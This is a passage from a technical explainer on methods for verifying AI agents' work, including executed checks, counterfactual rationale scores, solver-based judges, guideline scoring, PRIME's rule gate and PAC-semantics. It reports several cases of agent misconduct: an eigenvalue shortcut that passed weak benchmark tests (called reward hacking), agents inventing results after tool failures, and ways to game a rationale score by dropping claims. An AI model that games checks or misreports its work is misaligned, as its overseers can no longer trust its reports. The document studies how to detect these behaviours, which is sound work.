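| Verifier | Model | All 89 tasks | 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, strongest published result | DeepSeek V4 Flash | About 78 | About 28 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model as the first row | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
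| Best possible | Not applicable | 86 | 36 |

The lead over the strongest model judge is only about two tasks, and the researchers quoted that judge's result instead of rerunning the judge. Their scoring rule also counts a tie for first place between a passing run and a failing one as a success, although a user who picked one of the two at random would be wrong half the time. This favours Agent-as-a-Verifier, because a system that sorts runs into a few verdicts is likely to produce more ties than one that gives fine-grained scores. Without that rule, the lead might disappear.

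The six-task lead over the same-model judge is better evidence that running checks helps. That judge gave 139 of 180 runs a score between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its ranking. But checking a run took tens of minutes, while each of the judge's comparisons took seconds and producing the run took about three minutes.

Agent-as-a-Verifier got six of the mixed tasks wrong. In two, it accepted a failing run after checking it against files that the agent itself had changed. In another two, it refuted the only passing run because it read a requirement too literally. One of those runs had imported a standard Python module that the task didn't list. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive check, for instance because the check needed an image model that wasn't available.

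A stronger model avoided some errors of this kind. One task required version 1.36.8 of a library, but a fault in the converted record had replaced the output showing the version number. GPT-5.6 Luna found no such output and rejected a correct run. GPT-5.6 Terra didn't treat the missing output as proof of a wrong version, and verified the run from other evidence. Both models still accepted a failed database recovery after comparing it with the agent's own repaired database.

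The system can also check claims while an agent is still working. With its help, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. On one math problem, the agent's first answer was off by only about 10^−15, and the agent corrected it after the verifier refuted it. Each task ran only once with the verifier and once without. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time and computation.

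### A rewarded answer that breaks the rules

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue (a number λ) of a small matrix A and its eigenvector (a list of numbers v). The results must satisfy the equation that defines them, A times v equals λ times v, within a small tolerance for rounding.

To save time, one agent added a shortcut for finding eigenvectors of 2×2 matrices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) and an eigenvalue λ, it returned a scaled version of (b, λ − a) whenever b wasn't zero. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a computer can make the result inaccurate.

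The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke the condition. Its entries are roughly

a = b = −5.4 × 10^23, c = −0.53, d = 0.93.

Here λ differs from a by less than 1, but at that size the computer can store only numbers about 67 million apart. It therefore calculated λ − a as exactly zero and returned v = (−1, 0). The second entry of Av is then 0.53, while the second entry of λv is 0. NumPy, the standard library the agent was trying to beat, gives an answer that satisfies the condition for the same matrix.

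The benchmark had given this run full marks. Its two correctness tests reset the random number generator, so both check the same single matrix of each size. Its speed test generates 100 more matrices of each size but never checks the answers.

The verifier rejected the run and saved the matrix, so anyone who doubts the verdict can test the program on that matrix. The accuracy figures above treat the benchmark's marks as correct, so rejecting this run could only have lowered the verifier's score.

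### Negating a reason and running again

To test whether a stated reason affected the result, a verifier can make the reason false, rerun the process and see what changes. In the refund case, it could alter a copy of the login log so that the customer fails the identity check. If the agent still approves the refund, passing the check wasn't necessary for its decision.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to language models that match patients to clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, another model edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and the first model decided again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of the cases that passed an automatic validity check, depending on the system. A clinician who reviewed a sample judged about 80% of the edits valid, so some decisions may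 have stayed the same because of a bad edit. A model may also have had another reason it didn't list.

*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) defines a *Rationale Consistency Score* based on this idea. The paper's agent designs machine-learning pipelines. It chooses the data columns, model type and settings, and explains its choices. To negate a claim that a column matters, the verifier removes the column and retrains the model. To negate other claims, it switches the model type or changes a setting.

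Let Q(P) be the accuracy of pipeline P, and Q(P¬C) its accuracy with claim C negated. If the agent states n claims, the score is

RCS(P) = (1/n) · Σ max(0, Q(P) − Q(P¬C)),

where the sum runs over all n claims. A claim contributes nothing if negating it leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it.

Suppose a pipeline is 80% accurate and the agent states eight claims. Negating the first lowers accuracy to 76%, and negating the second lowers it to 78%. Negating any of the other six has no effect. The score is

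(0.04 + 0.02 + 6 × 0) / 8 = 0.0075.

The agent can raise its score without changing the pipeline. If it leaves out one of the six claims that don't matter, the score rises to 0.06/7, or about 0.0086. If it leaves out all six, the score is 0.03, four times the original. Stating only the first claim gives 0.04, even though this omits a reason that matters.

The score shows whether a column helps the pipeline, not whether the agent chose it for that reason. It can also miss columns that matter, because removing only one of two columns that contain the same information may not change the score. The software used in the experiments partly addresses this by removing several columns at once when the agent makes three or more such claims, but the result is then less informative about each claim.

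### How the score behaves under pressure

Lee and colleagues tested the score on six tasks: credit scoring, breast cancer recurrence, a synthetic dataset with 500 columns, product descriptions, butterfly photographs and electricity prices. One language model, Solar Pro 3, generated all the pipelines. The researchers ran each setting with three random seeds, for 180 runs in total, and later added 90 runs with a different search method. In most runs, the agent made 16 to 19 proposals and the search objective was to maximise accuracy plus a weight times the score.

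Sometimes the software can't parse any claims or run any of the tests, so the score gives no signal. The software then reports a small default value that could be mistaken for a measurement. This happened for 0% to 9.3% of proposals, depending on the task.

A more serious problem in the original setup was that the score had very little influence on the search. Its average contribution to the objective was between 0.007 and 0.089 times the standard deviation of accuracy across proposals, partly because another rule reduced the score's weight when accuracy was low. The agent therefore had almost nothing to gain from exploiting the score, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence that the score is reliable.

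They then raised the weight until the ratio reached 63.7 on one task, but the agent still didn't state fewer claims. When a prompt explained the scoring rule and asked for fewer claims, the agent stated 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six tasks, so it could evidently shorten its lists. But the search had little chance of showing that this might help, because the feedback never mentioned the number of claims and no run had more than 38 proposals. Removing a claim also didn't always raise the score, because the software tested some claims together.

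On some tasks, passing the test was a less reliable sign of faithfulness when the agent could query the test before committing to its claims.

Using the score as a target may also do harm. When it was added to the objective for the product descriptions, accuracy on test data fell from 0.794 to 0.675 and the score fell from 0.163 to 0.056. This happened on only one of the six tasks.

All of these results are noisy. The researchers happened to run one configuration twice with the same seeds, and the second run's score was between 0.61 and 2.71 times the first's, depending on the task. Test accuracy differed by up to 0.048. This estimate of the noise comes from a single pair of runs. With 15 runs per task, the statistical tests could detect only large trends in the number of claims, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

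The smaller datasets add to the noise. The credit test set has about 200 applicants, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.005. That is more than ten times the smallest drop the software counts as more than noise, so a claim can appear to matter because the prediction for one applicant changed.

### Limits of running code

Running code tests only the inputs that somebody tries. The agent with the eigenvalue shortcut had tested 500 ordinary random matrices of each size without a failure. By the spot-check formula, that is enough to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of such matrices fail. It says nothing about matrices that mix entries near 10^23 with entries near 1, because the agent's random generator would practically never produce one. (Formal proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has stated precisely.)

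A program can also produce the reported number by a different method from the one described. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 code repositories from AI research agents, each of which was supposed to come with a report. They set aside 92 as untestable, mostly because datasets or trained models were missing. Thirty-three of the remaining 96 reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those the code didn't match the report's claims. Running the code had revealed nothing wrong in these eight, but the researchers' system caught the mismatch in seven of them by reading the code.

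A failed reproduction may not refute a claim either. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun produced 30.66. But the full pipeline couldn't run because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. Shen and colleagues labelled the case "blocked" to distinguish it from a mismatch.

Someone also has to interpret the results correctly. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that models delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others claimed more than the evidence allowed.

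Running an agent's code doesn't show what the agent intended. Sun, Chen and colleagues call the eigenvalue shortcut reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the benchmark's scoring. The agent's later tests showed a failure on a 2×2 matrix, and it kept the shortcut anyway. But it may have overlooked the failure or thought such matrices too rare to matter, and the counterexample isn't enough to tell whether it cheated deliberately.

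Running a program cannot show that it follows the right policy. A test can confirm that a shop's software pays refunds on day 30, but whether "within 30 days" includes that day depends on the shop's rules.

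## Checking steps against written rules

A program can apply the shop's refund policy only after somebody has translated it into exact conditions. Suppose the shop counts day 30 as within the period and gives no refunds on sale items. A refund is then due exactly when

identified AND undamaged AND days ≤ 30 AND NOT on sale.

The verifier attaches a fact to each condition. The login log shows that the customer passed the identity check, and the order database shows that 19 days have passed and that the customer paid full price. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, then looks for a case where the rule and the facts hold but no refund is due. If there is no such case, it follows that the refund is due.

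No available fact shows whether the recycled kettle was damaged. If the verifier leaves the damage condition open, the solver can derive neither the refund nor its refusal, so the step is undetermined. This requires a system that lets conditions stay open, and some don't.

### From a request to a formula

Writing such conditions by hand is slow, so Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, give most of the translation to a language model. Their system judges whether an agent's run broke the user's instructions or a safety rule:

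1. A model breaks the request into small questions about the run, such as whether the agent booked a flight.
2. Ordinary code reads the answers it can find in structured records, such as prices and dates. A model answers the rest, seeing only the relevant part of the trace.
3. A model writes the rules and answers in Dafny, a programming language that lets a programmer state conditions the code must satisfy.
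4. Dafny passes them to a solver called Z3, and the system returns "safe" or "unsafe".

In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on March 16 and a $300 hotel stay from March 15. The total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the verdict is "unsafe". Once both dates are in the formula, the solver will detect the one-day mismatch, which a model reading a long log might miss.

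But the formula doesn't match the user's rule, because it requires check-in on or after the arrival date. The solver would therefore also approve a hotel stay starting March 17, which would leave the traveller without a room for a night. Testing the formula on the example booking wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the result is correct for that booking.

The paper also contains two versions of a rule about sending customers' personal data to outsiders. One requires the agent to warn the user beforehand and ask for confirmation, while the other requires only confirmation. An agent that gets confirmation without giving a warning breaks the first version but satisfies the second, and the solver would give either verdict with equal certainty.

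### How well FormalJudge works

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on runs by seven agent models on three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. They compared it with the same model judging runs directly, and with versions that reasoned step by step, saw labelled examples, received a tidied-up trace or wrote Python checks. The Python version did best on average among these alternatives. The table gives the mean accuracy over the seven agents.

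| Benchmark | Typical violation | Direct judge | Judge writing Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Clicking a phishing link | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench | Breaking a constraint on a delivery or trip | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers | Inventing a result after a tool fails | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge was the most accurate method for every agent on every benchmark. The paper reports an average improvement of 16.6% over the direct judge, but averaging its individual results gives 17.7 percentage points.

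These figures partly measure agreement between models. According to the main text, three frontier models voted to decide the right answers, and one of them was Claude Opus 4.5 itself.

An appendix gives a different account for Deceivers, where the improvement is largest. The researchers broke the agent's tools and counted a run as deceptive if the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas says almost exactly that:

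tool error AND substantive answer AND NOT disclosed.

FormalJudge therefore started with something close to the definition of the label, while the direct judge had to infer that definition. This advantage may help explain why a judge with only 7 billion parameters was over 90% accurate when judging agents with 72 billion.

The solver probably contributes little to these scores. By the time it runs, every fact has a fixed value, and a line of Python evaluating the same formula would return the same result. Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny does better because it can prove a property for all possible inputs, but here it checks only one run. It seems likelier that the scores come from asking small questions separately. Testing this would require combining the same answers in Python, which their detection tests didn't do.

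Formulas may be more useful as feedback. When Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the agent and was shown which formula it had violated, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision. The best prompting method without formulas reached 85.5%. However, if a formula mistranslates the written rule, the agent will revise its work to satisfy the wrong rule.

### Valid combination, false premises

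Suppose a refund depends on three conditions: the customer passed the identity check, the kettle is undamaged and the purchase is recent enough. A model extracts each fact correctly 95% of the time, independently. All three facts are right with probability

0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

In the other 14% of cases, the solver applies the rules correctly to at least one false premise. It guarantees only that the verdict follows from the facts it is given. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, it establishes validity but not groundedness.

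The errors mostly hurt honest customers. If all three conditions hold, one wrong fact causes a refusal, so the verifier wrongly refuses about 14% of valid claims. If the kettle is cracked but the other two conditions hold, the verifier approves the refund only when the model gets the crack wrong and the other two facts right, which happens about 4.5% of the time.

FormalJudge's check for deception uses 15 facts. If each had a 95% chance of being right, all 15 would be right only 46% of the time, although many of the errors wouldn't change the verdict. Misreading one message can also make several facts wrong at once.

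Zhou and colleagues claim that their design is immune to persuasion because the solver ignores the agent's explanations. But a model still has to read the agent's words to decide, for instance, whether the agent warned the user, so a misleading message could put a false fact into the formula. They acknowledge that most of the remaining errors come from breaking down the request and extracting the facts, which formal verification can't fix.

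Vague words in a rule are a problem even when the model reads the trace correctly. In the phishing example, the rule forbids clicking "suspicious" links, and the system checks whether the link leads to an unknown domain. One security expert might accept that definition and another might worry more about a familiar domain with one letter changed, but the solver gives a definite answer either way.

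FormalJudge also cannot mark a fact as unknown, so its verdict on the uninspected kettle would again depend on how the first stage phrased the question.

The system looks for violations and labels everything else safe, so it passes any case the rules don't cover. The phishing program checks for two violations. If it finds neither, it returns "safe" with the explanation "Properly warned about scam". It would return the same explanation for an agent that read the email and never mentioned the scam.

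### Scoring steps against expert guidelines

Medical guidelines leave room for judgement, which is hard to express in yes-or-no conditions. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the guideline as text and estimates the probability that a diagnosis is right. Its system, GLEAN, checks an agent that examines a patient's record, orders tests and makes a diagnosis.

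GLEAN retrieves one or three guidelines for the proposed diagnosis. For each step, a language model answers YES or NO when asked whether the step is appropriate and consistent with a guideline. The score is the probability the model gives to YES, divided by its total probability for YES and NO. With three guidelines, GLEAN uses both the average score and the lowest.

It then converts the scores to log-odds and adds them up, giving later steps more weight. For a run of T steps, the total is

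S = Σ β^(T−t) · ln(s_t / (1 − s_t)),

where t runs from 1 to T and β is 0.5. Suppose three steps score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 against one guideline. Their log-odds are 1.39, −0.85 and 2.20, so

S = 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.5 × (−0.85) + 2.20 ≈ 2.12.

To turn S into a probability, GLEAN fits a logistic regression to 100 runs whose diagnoses are known to be right or wrong:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b)).

If w were 1 and b were 0, the example would get a probability of 89%. The aim is *calibration*, meaning that about 80% of the diagnoses given a probability of 80% are right. GLEAN averages over many plausible values of w and b, because 100 runs can't determine them exactly.

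This scoring method suits a diagnosis, where early steps rest on little information, but it would be a poor way to enforce a mandatory condition. If a refund agent skipped the identity check in the first of five steps, that step would count only a sixteenth as much as the last.

GLEAN gathers more evidence when the probability is too uncertain, meaning its entropy is above 0.5. With natural logarithms, that is a probability between about 20% and 80%. GLEAN then adds another guideline for the proposed diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses. If a step fits a competing diagnosis well, GLEAN subtracts 0.2 times that diagnosis's log-odds from the step's own log-odds. For example, a step that scores 0.8 for the proposed diagnosis and 0.9 for a competing one drops to 0.72.

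### Results on three diseases

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues used hospital records of patients with diverticulitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis for the test. They evaluated 2,000 runs for each of two agent models, half of them with the right diagnosis. The table shows the results for the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

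| Verifier | AUROC | Brier score | Model calls per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 16 attempts | 0.837 | 0.189 | 78.3 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.857 | 0.155 | 4.7 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.914 | 0.118 | 14.0 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.935 | 0.099 | 20.3 |

When GLEAN used a single guideline, replacing the guideline's text with an empty placeholder lowered AUROC from 0.857 to 0.632. Using GLEAN's scores with three guidelines to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the agent's accuracy from 52% to 77%.

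The extra checks may work less well in a hospital. The researchers took the competing diagnoses from the agent's answers for patients with the same disease, but a hospital wouldn't know which disease a new patient has. The accuracy of GLEAN's probabilities also depends on the agent. When GLEAN used the larger model, the average gap between its probabilities and actual accuracy was 5.5 percentage points on that model's own runs and 11.7 on the smaller model's.

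GLEAN's probability applies to the final diagnosis, since the researchers had no labels for individual steps. A low step score also doesn't show whether the step was refuted or undetermined, because the model is instructed to answer NO if a step contradicts the facts, lacks support, or skips a required check.

Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs with GLEAN's scores and rated GLEAN's overall usefulness at 4.67 out of 5. When they marked the agent's first mistake, they didn't always choose the same step (Cohen's kappa was 0.78). The study did not test whether the scores helped them find more mistakes.

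### Fixing the rules before reading the evidence

A model that translates the rules after reading the evidence can adjust them to fit. If a kettle has no inspection record, the model might decide that the policy doesn't require one. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) prevents this by fixing the translated rules before the model reads the evidence, just as a prover must fix its list of answers before spot checks begin.

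In their main example, a company decides whether to investigate a report of a software vulnerability. It accepts a report that has a description and either

- a severity rating and an advisory reviewed by a curator, or
- a link to a published security advisory.

PRIME calls each sufficient combination of checks a *route*. A person or a model writes the routes from the specification alone. A separate program called the runtime records a fingerprint of the routes before it allows any checks. It then enters each result in a ledger as true, false or unknown.

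The agent chooses what to check, but the runtime rejects any conclusion without a completed route. If the curator's review is missing, the runtime can direct the agent to the advisory link. It can also run the remaining checks itself if the agent stops early.

Khosravi and Huo prove that two cases with the same specification get the same rules, whatever their evidence, if any random choices are also the same. They also prove that, however the agent behaves, every conclusion PRIME reports has a completed route in the ledger, either its own or that of a stronger conclusion. Anyone with the rules and the ledger can confirm this without trusting the agent.

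They also tested the first property on 70 pairs of cases that differed only in hidden evidence. In every pair, both cases got identical rules. When they gave the rule writer the true values and the answer key, the two cases got different rules in 55 of the pairs.

None of this makes the conclusion true. If the runtime records results faithfully and doesn't overstate them in its report, the guarantee is

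P(false conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong ledger entry).

The three refund conditions are each wrong 5% of the time, so the last term is at most the sum of their error rates, 15%, even if the errors aren't independent.

PRIME handles missing information more carefully than FormalJudge. It doesn't count an unknown entry as a failure, so the agent can look for another route to a refund. For example, a shop might accept a photograph instead of an inspection. If the agent can't complete any route to a refund, PRIME can still report a weaker conclusion, such as that the customer bought the kettle within 30 days. If it can't reach any conclusion under the rules, it abstains.

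### What the gate adds

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public security, medical and financial records. They planted unmet requirements in many of the tasks, so the error rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B could see the routes and its own ledger but was free to report any conclusion. It reported unsupported conclusions in 26.7% of tasks. In 67 cases, its ledger already showed a failed check on every route to the conclusion it gave.

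With the gate, the rate fell to zero. The theorem guarantees this here because the benchmark treats the supplied rules as correct and ordinary code reads every value exactly.

Refusing conclusions lowered the agent's score from 38.0 to 30.1 out of 100 on a scale that gives more points for stronger supported conclusions, because the agent often stopped after reaching a weak conclusion. Suggesting the next check raised the score to 45.5, and letting the runtime finish the checks raised it to 59.2, the highest score possible on these tasks.

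The researchers also adapted GLEAN to the same tasks. The adapted version accepted 311 of 338 supported conclusions, but also 69 of 128 unsupported ones. Because the tasks suit strict rules and this version had no further guidelines to consult, the result is weak evidence about GLEAN's value in medicine. But it shows the risk of using a probability where a rule requires a particular check.

PRIME's advantage disappeared when a language model had to judge written evidence. On 240 such tasks, 30 of the 298 judgments that entered the ledger were wrong. PRIME reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for the agent without a gate.

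Asking the same model for a second judgment, without showing it the first, reduced the wrong entries to 6 of 222 and the unsupported conclusions to 0.8%. The second judgment blocked 19 wrong entries, but it also blocked 46 correct ones. Both remaining unsupported conclusions came from a vague condition, whether an advisory "names" the affected package. The text mentioned a product whose name differed from the package's official identifier. The model counted that as naming the package, but the benchmark did not.

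### A missing exception

Khosravi and Huo then had Qwen2.5-32B write rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. The possible conclusions from these rules were that a trial's results must be reported, that they are due, or that the sponsor submitted them late. The researchers applied the rules to 1,999 trial registrations and compared the conclusions with those of an independent tracker.

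In 70 cases, the rules gave a stronger conclusion than the tracker did. Of these, 55 involved a trial whose sponsor had filed a certification, which can extend the deadline under the regulation. The rules left out that extension, so PRIME could conclude that a sponsor was late when it wasn't, even with a completed route and correct ledger entries throughout.

A second set of rules, written by an AI coding assistant, agreed with the tracker on 98.5% of the trials it classified. But it classified only 26.3% of the trials, compared with 92.4% for the first set.

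The tracker isn't a legal authority and may be wrong about some trials. Still, somebody found the omission only by comparing the rules' conclusions with another source, because PRIME's own records would have shown no error.

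## Testing rules on records with hidden values

A regulation sets a trial sponsor's deadline, but agents also rely on rules that only describe what usually happens. Suppose the customer who returned the kettle wants to buy a new one on credit. The shop's agent agrees because employed customers who have had an account for over a year usually pay on time. No rule book can settle that step, but the shop can test it on records of past credit sales, even if some records are missing values.

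*PAC-semantics* measures how often such a rule holds. Leslie Valiant proposed it in 2000 to describe what a program achieves when it learns a rule from data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" means the rule may fail in a small share of cases, and "probably" means there is a small risk that the sample was misleading. A rule is *(1 − ε)-valid* if it holds with probability at least 1 − ε for a case drawn at random from the population, so a 0.98-valid rule fails in at most 2% of cases.

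Juba (2012) points out in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* that planning programs already depend on rules of this kind, such as "nothing changes unless an action changes it". An agent that saves a file and expects to find it an hour later is using that rule. The rule isn't strictly true, but plans based on it usually work.

### Which records settle a rule

In this theory, a *masking process* hides some of the values in each record but never alters any, so the visible values are correct. *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba, 2019) describes how values can be missing because a study never records certain facts, a noisy transmission loses values at random, or survey respondents with unusually high or low incomes decline to answer. *Learnability with PAC Semantics for Multi-agent Beliefs* (2023) adds that an agent may be unable to observe everything at once.

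A formula is *witnessed* as true or false when the visible values settle it. The credit rule has the form "if A and B then C", which is false only when A and B are true and C is false. The rule therefore holds if A is false, B is false or C is true, regardless of the other values.

| Record | A: account over a year old | B: has a job | C: paid on time | "If A and B then C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
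| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | True |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | False |
| 3 | No | Blank | Blank | True, because A is false |
| 4 | Blank | Blank | Yes | True, because C is true |
| 5 | Yes | Blank | No | Open: false if B is true, true if B is false |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Blank | Open: depends on C |
| 7 | Blank | Blank | Blank | Open |

Records 3 and 4 settle the rule despite having two blanks each, while a single blank leaves records 5 and 6 open.

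The verifier works out each part of a formula separately and then combines the results, which leaves some obvious truths open. If C is blank, "she paid on time or she didn't" stays open because neither half has a value. The verifier could instead try every way of filling in the blanks, but Juba's 2012 paper notes that there is probably no fast way to do this for every formula.

### A thousand records

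Suppose the shop draws 1,000 past credit sales at random. In 900 of them the visible values show that the rule held, in 20 they show that it failed, and in the other 80 they are not enough to tell. The rule's validity in the sample is then between 0.90, if it failed in all 80 of those sales, and 0.98, if it held in all of them.

The sample may also differ from the population. For m records and a risk δ of being misled, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

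γ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, use the same formula for their estimates. With 1,000 records and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.043. The shop can therefore be confident that the rule is at least 0.857-valid among all such customers. At the upper end, 0.98 plus the margin is more than 1, so the inequality gives no useful limit there. (An exact binomial calculation is tighter, and gives a range from about 0.88 to 0.988.)

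To see what more data would do, suppose the shop either collects 100,000 records with the same pattern of blanks or traces the missing values and finds that the rule held in 95% of the open cases.

| Records | Validity in the sample | Margin | Range for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with 8% open | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.043 | 0.857 to 1 |
| 100,000, with 8% open | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.896 to 0.984 |
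| 1,000, none open | 0.976 | 0.043 | 0.933 to 1 |
| 100,000, none open | 0.976 | 0.004 | 0.972 to 0.980 |

Collecting a hundred times as many records makes the margin of error ten times smaller but doesn't change the gap between 0.90 and 0.98. Closing that gap requires more complete records, though not every hidden value has to be filled in. Record 5 needs only the customer's job, and record 6 needs only the payment.

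The 80 open records may differ from the rest, so dropping them and reporting 900 out of 920, or 97.8%, could be misleading. If the shop sells unpaid debts to a collection agency and then deletes the entries, many of the open records will belong to people who didn't pay. Juba (2012) makes the general point that nobody can safely guess a hidden value from other records when the value itself may affect whether it is visible. Guessing might work if whether a value is hidden doesn't depend on the value.

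### How often a failure is visible

The worst case is a database that hides every failure of the rule. Suppose the shop loses the payment entry of everyone who defaults, and also of some customers who paid and then closed their accounts, so a blank could mean either. Ge and Juba (2026) argue in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* that no sample, however large, can then distinguish a rule that always holds from one that often fails. This depends on some customers who paid also having blanks, because if only defaulters had them, a blank would identify a defaulter.

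A verifier can do better if it knows that failures are visible reasonably often. Let η be the lowest probability that a failure shows up in the record when it happens. A rule that fails in more than a fraction ε of cases will then visibly fail in at least a fraction ηε of records. Michael proved this in 2010 for a simpler setting.

In the credit example, 2% of the records show a failure. If at least half of all failures are visible, the true failure rate in the sample should be no more than about 4%, so the rule is roughly 0.96-valid or better. Counting every open record as a failure gives only 0.90. But if η could be as low as 0.2, the limit on the failure rate rises to 10%, which also gives only 0.90.

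Setting η requires knowing how the blanks arise. Juba's 2019 paper shows that if a fair coin toss decides whether each value is hidden, a failure involving k values is fully visible with probability 1/2^k, or one in eight for the credit rule. When the cause of the blanks is unclear, the shop could estimate η by tracing a random sample of the open cases, which again means completing some records.

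Hidden failures also increase the number of records a verifier needs. If the records are complete and none shows a failure, about 150 are enough to say with 95% confidence that a rule is 0.98-valid, much as in the spot-check formula. If only one failure in ten is visible, the number rises to about 1,500. A better test can't avoid the increase, because Ge and Juba prove a lower limit for any method that accepts perfect rules and rejects those below the required validity. With the same figures, that limit is about 576 records in the worst case.

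### Errors add along a proof

An agent's argument may combine several rules that each hold most of the time. Suppose it uses five, each 0.98-valid. Among 1,000 customers, each rule fails for at most 20, so at most 100 customers are exceptions to one or more of the rules. For the remaining customers, who number at least 900, all five rules hold, and so does any conclusion that follows from them. The conclusion is therefore at least 0.90-valid.

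In general, the failure rates add up. If rule i is (1 − ε_i)-valid, the conclusion is at least

1 − (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k)

valid. Twenty rules at 0.98 guarantee only 0.60, and fifty guarantee nothing.

The true figure may be much higher. If all five rules fail for the same 20 customers, all five hold for the other 980 of the 1,000. If their failures are independent, all five hold about 90.4% of the time and all twenty about 66.8%. A conclusion can also be true when one of its premises is false. But Juba's 2012 paper proves that the bound on all the premises holding can't be improved without knowing more about the population. As long as no rule follows from the others, each rule could fail on different cases in some possible population.

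Blanks make this worse. If the open records limit the shop to a guarantee of 0.90 for each rule, it can guarantee only 0.50 for five such rules together and nothing for ten, even before allowing for sampling error.

### Checking the conclusion record by record

The bound is loose because it measures each rule separately and ignores which cases the failures have in common. Juba's algorithm, DecidePAC, avoids this by testing the conclusion directly on each record. The verifier supplies the conclusion, some background rules and a tolerated failure rate ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

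1. It takes a partly hidden record and puts the visible values into the background rules and the conclusion.
2. It asks a solver whether the conclusion now follows.
3. If the solver finds no proof, the algorithm counts a failure, whether the conclusion is false or merely open.
4. After m records, it rejects the conclusion if there are more than εm failures, and otherwise accepts it.

Juba illustrates the idea with an aviary where every bird flies unless it is a penguin, and penguins eat fish. A visitor at feeding time sees that most of the birds don't eat fish, so those birds aren't penguins and can fly. If 90 of 100 birds visibly leave the fish alone, the solver proves that those 90 can fly, even though the visitor never saw a bird fly.

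Background rules can therefore fill some of the blanks in the shop's records. Suppose the shop marks an account "in good standing" only if the customer paid on time, and 50 of the 80 open records have that mark. The credit rule then holds in 950 records instead of 900, and the range in the sample narrows to between 0.95 and 0.98.

Juba's theorem says how reliable the answer is. For a margin γ and a risk of error δ, the algorithm needs

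m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

records. With γ and δ both at 0.05, that is about 600. If the verifier sets ε to 0.10, then with at least 95% probability the algorithm

- rejects if "the background rules imply the conclusion" is less than 0.85-valid;
- accepts if there are some further rules that complete a proof of the conclusion and are all witnessed as true together on at least 95% of the records.

Between these cases, the algorithm may give either answer. The further rules have to exist, but the algorithm never writes them down, which is why Juba calls the learning "implicit". The proof also has to be simple enough for the solver to find, and it must still be a proof after the visible values are substituted into it. Juba shows that several standard kinds of logical proof meet this second condition.

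The requirement that rules be witnessed connects the proof to the data. If the masking process hides every value, step 1 changes nothing, and for every record the solver checks only whether the conclusion follows from the background rules. Extra records then don't help, and the task is ordinary deduction. If instead every value is visible, the verifier can just count how often the conclusion is true.

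The theorem doesn't guarantee that the background rules are correct. If the shop sometimes closes accounts in good standing after a late payment, the algorithm will count some late payers as having paid on time.

### Showing the rules that were used

DecidePAC returns an answer without stating the general rules behind it, which may not satisfy someone reviewing the decision. Juba's 2019 method searches backwards from the conclusion for a proof, adding any rule it needs that no record contradicts, and the reviewer can then read those rules. Juba suggests using the method on records of legitimate transactions to find which visible features guarantee legitimacy, then checking future transactions for those features.

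Explicit rules can miss a conclusion that record-by-record checking would find. Suppose a customer counts as creditworthy if she has either savings or a guarantor. Half of the records show only savings, and the other half show only a guarantor. Every record supports the conclusion, but neither "customers have savings" nor "customers have a guarantor" is true in enough records to be learned. A method that looks for one such fact at a time will miss the conclusion, while DecidePAC can use a different fact for each record.

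The explicit method also discards a rule after one visible counterexample, so it would discard the credit rule because of the 20 failures. Ge and Juba suggest tolerating a small share of counterexamples, but the failure rates would then add up again. They leave a tighter guarantee as an open problem.

### Rules about everyone

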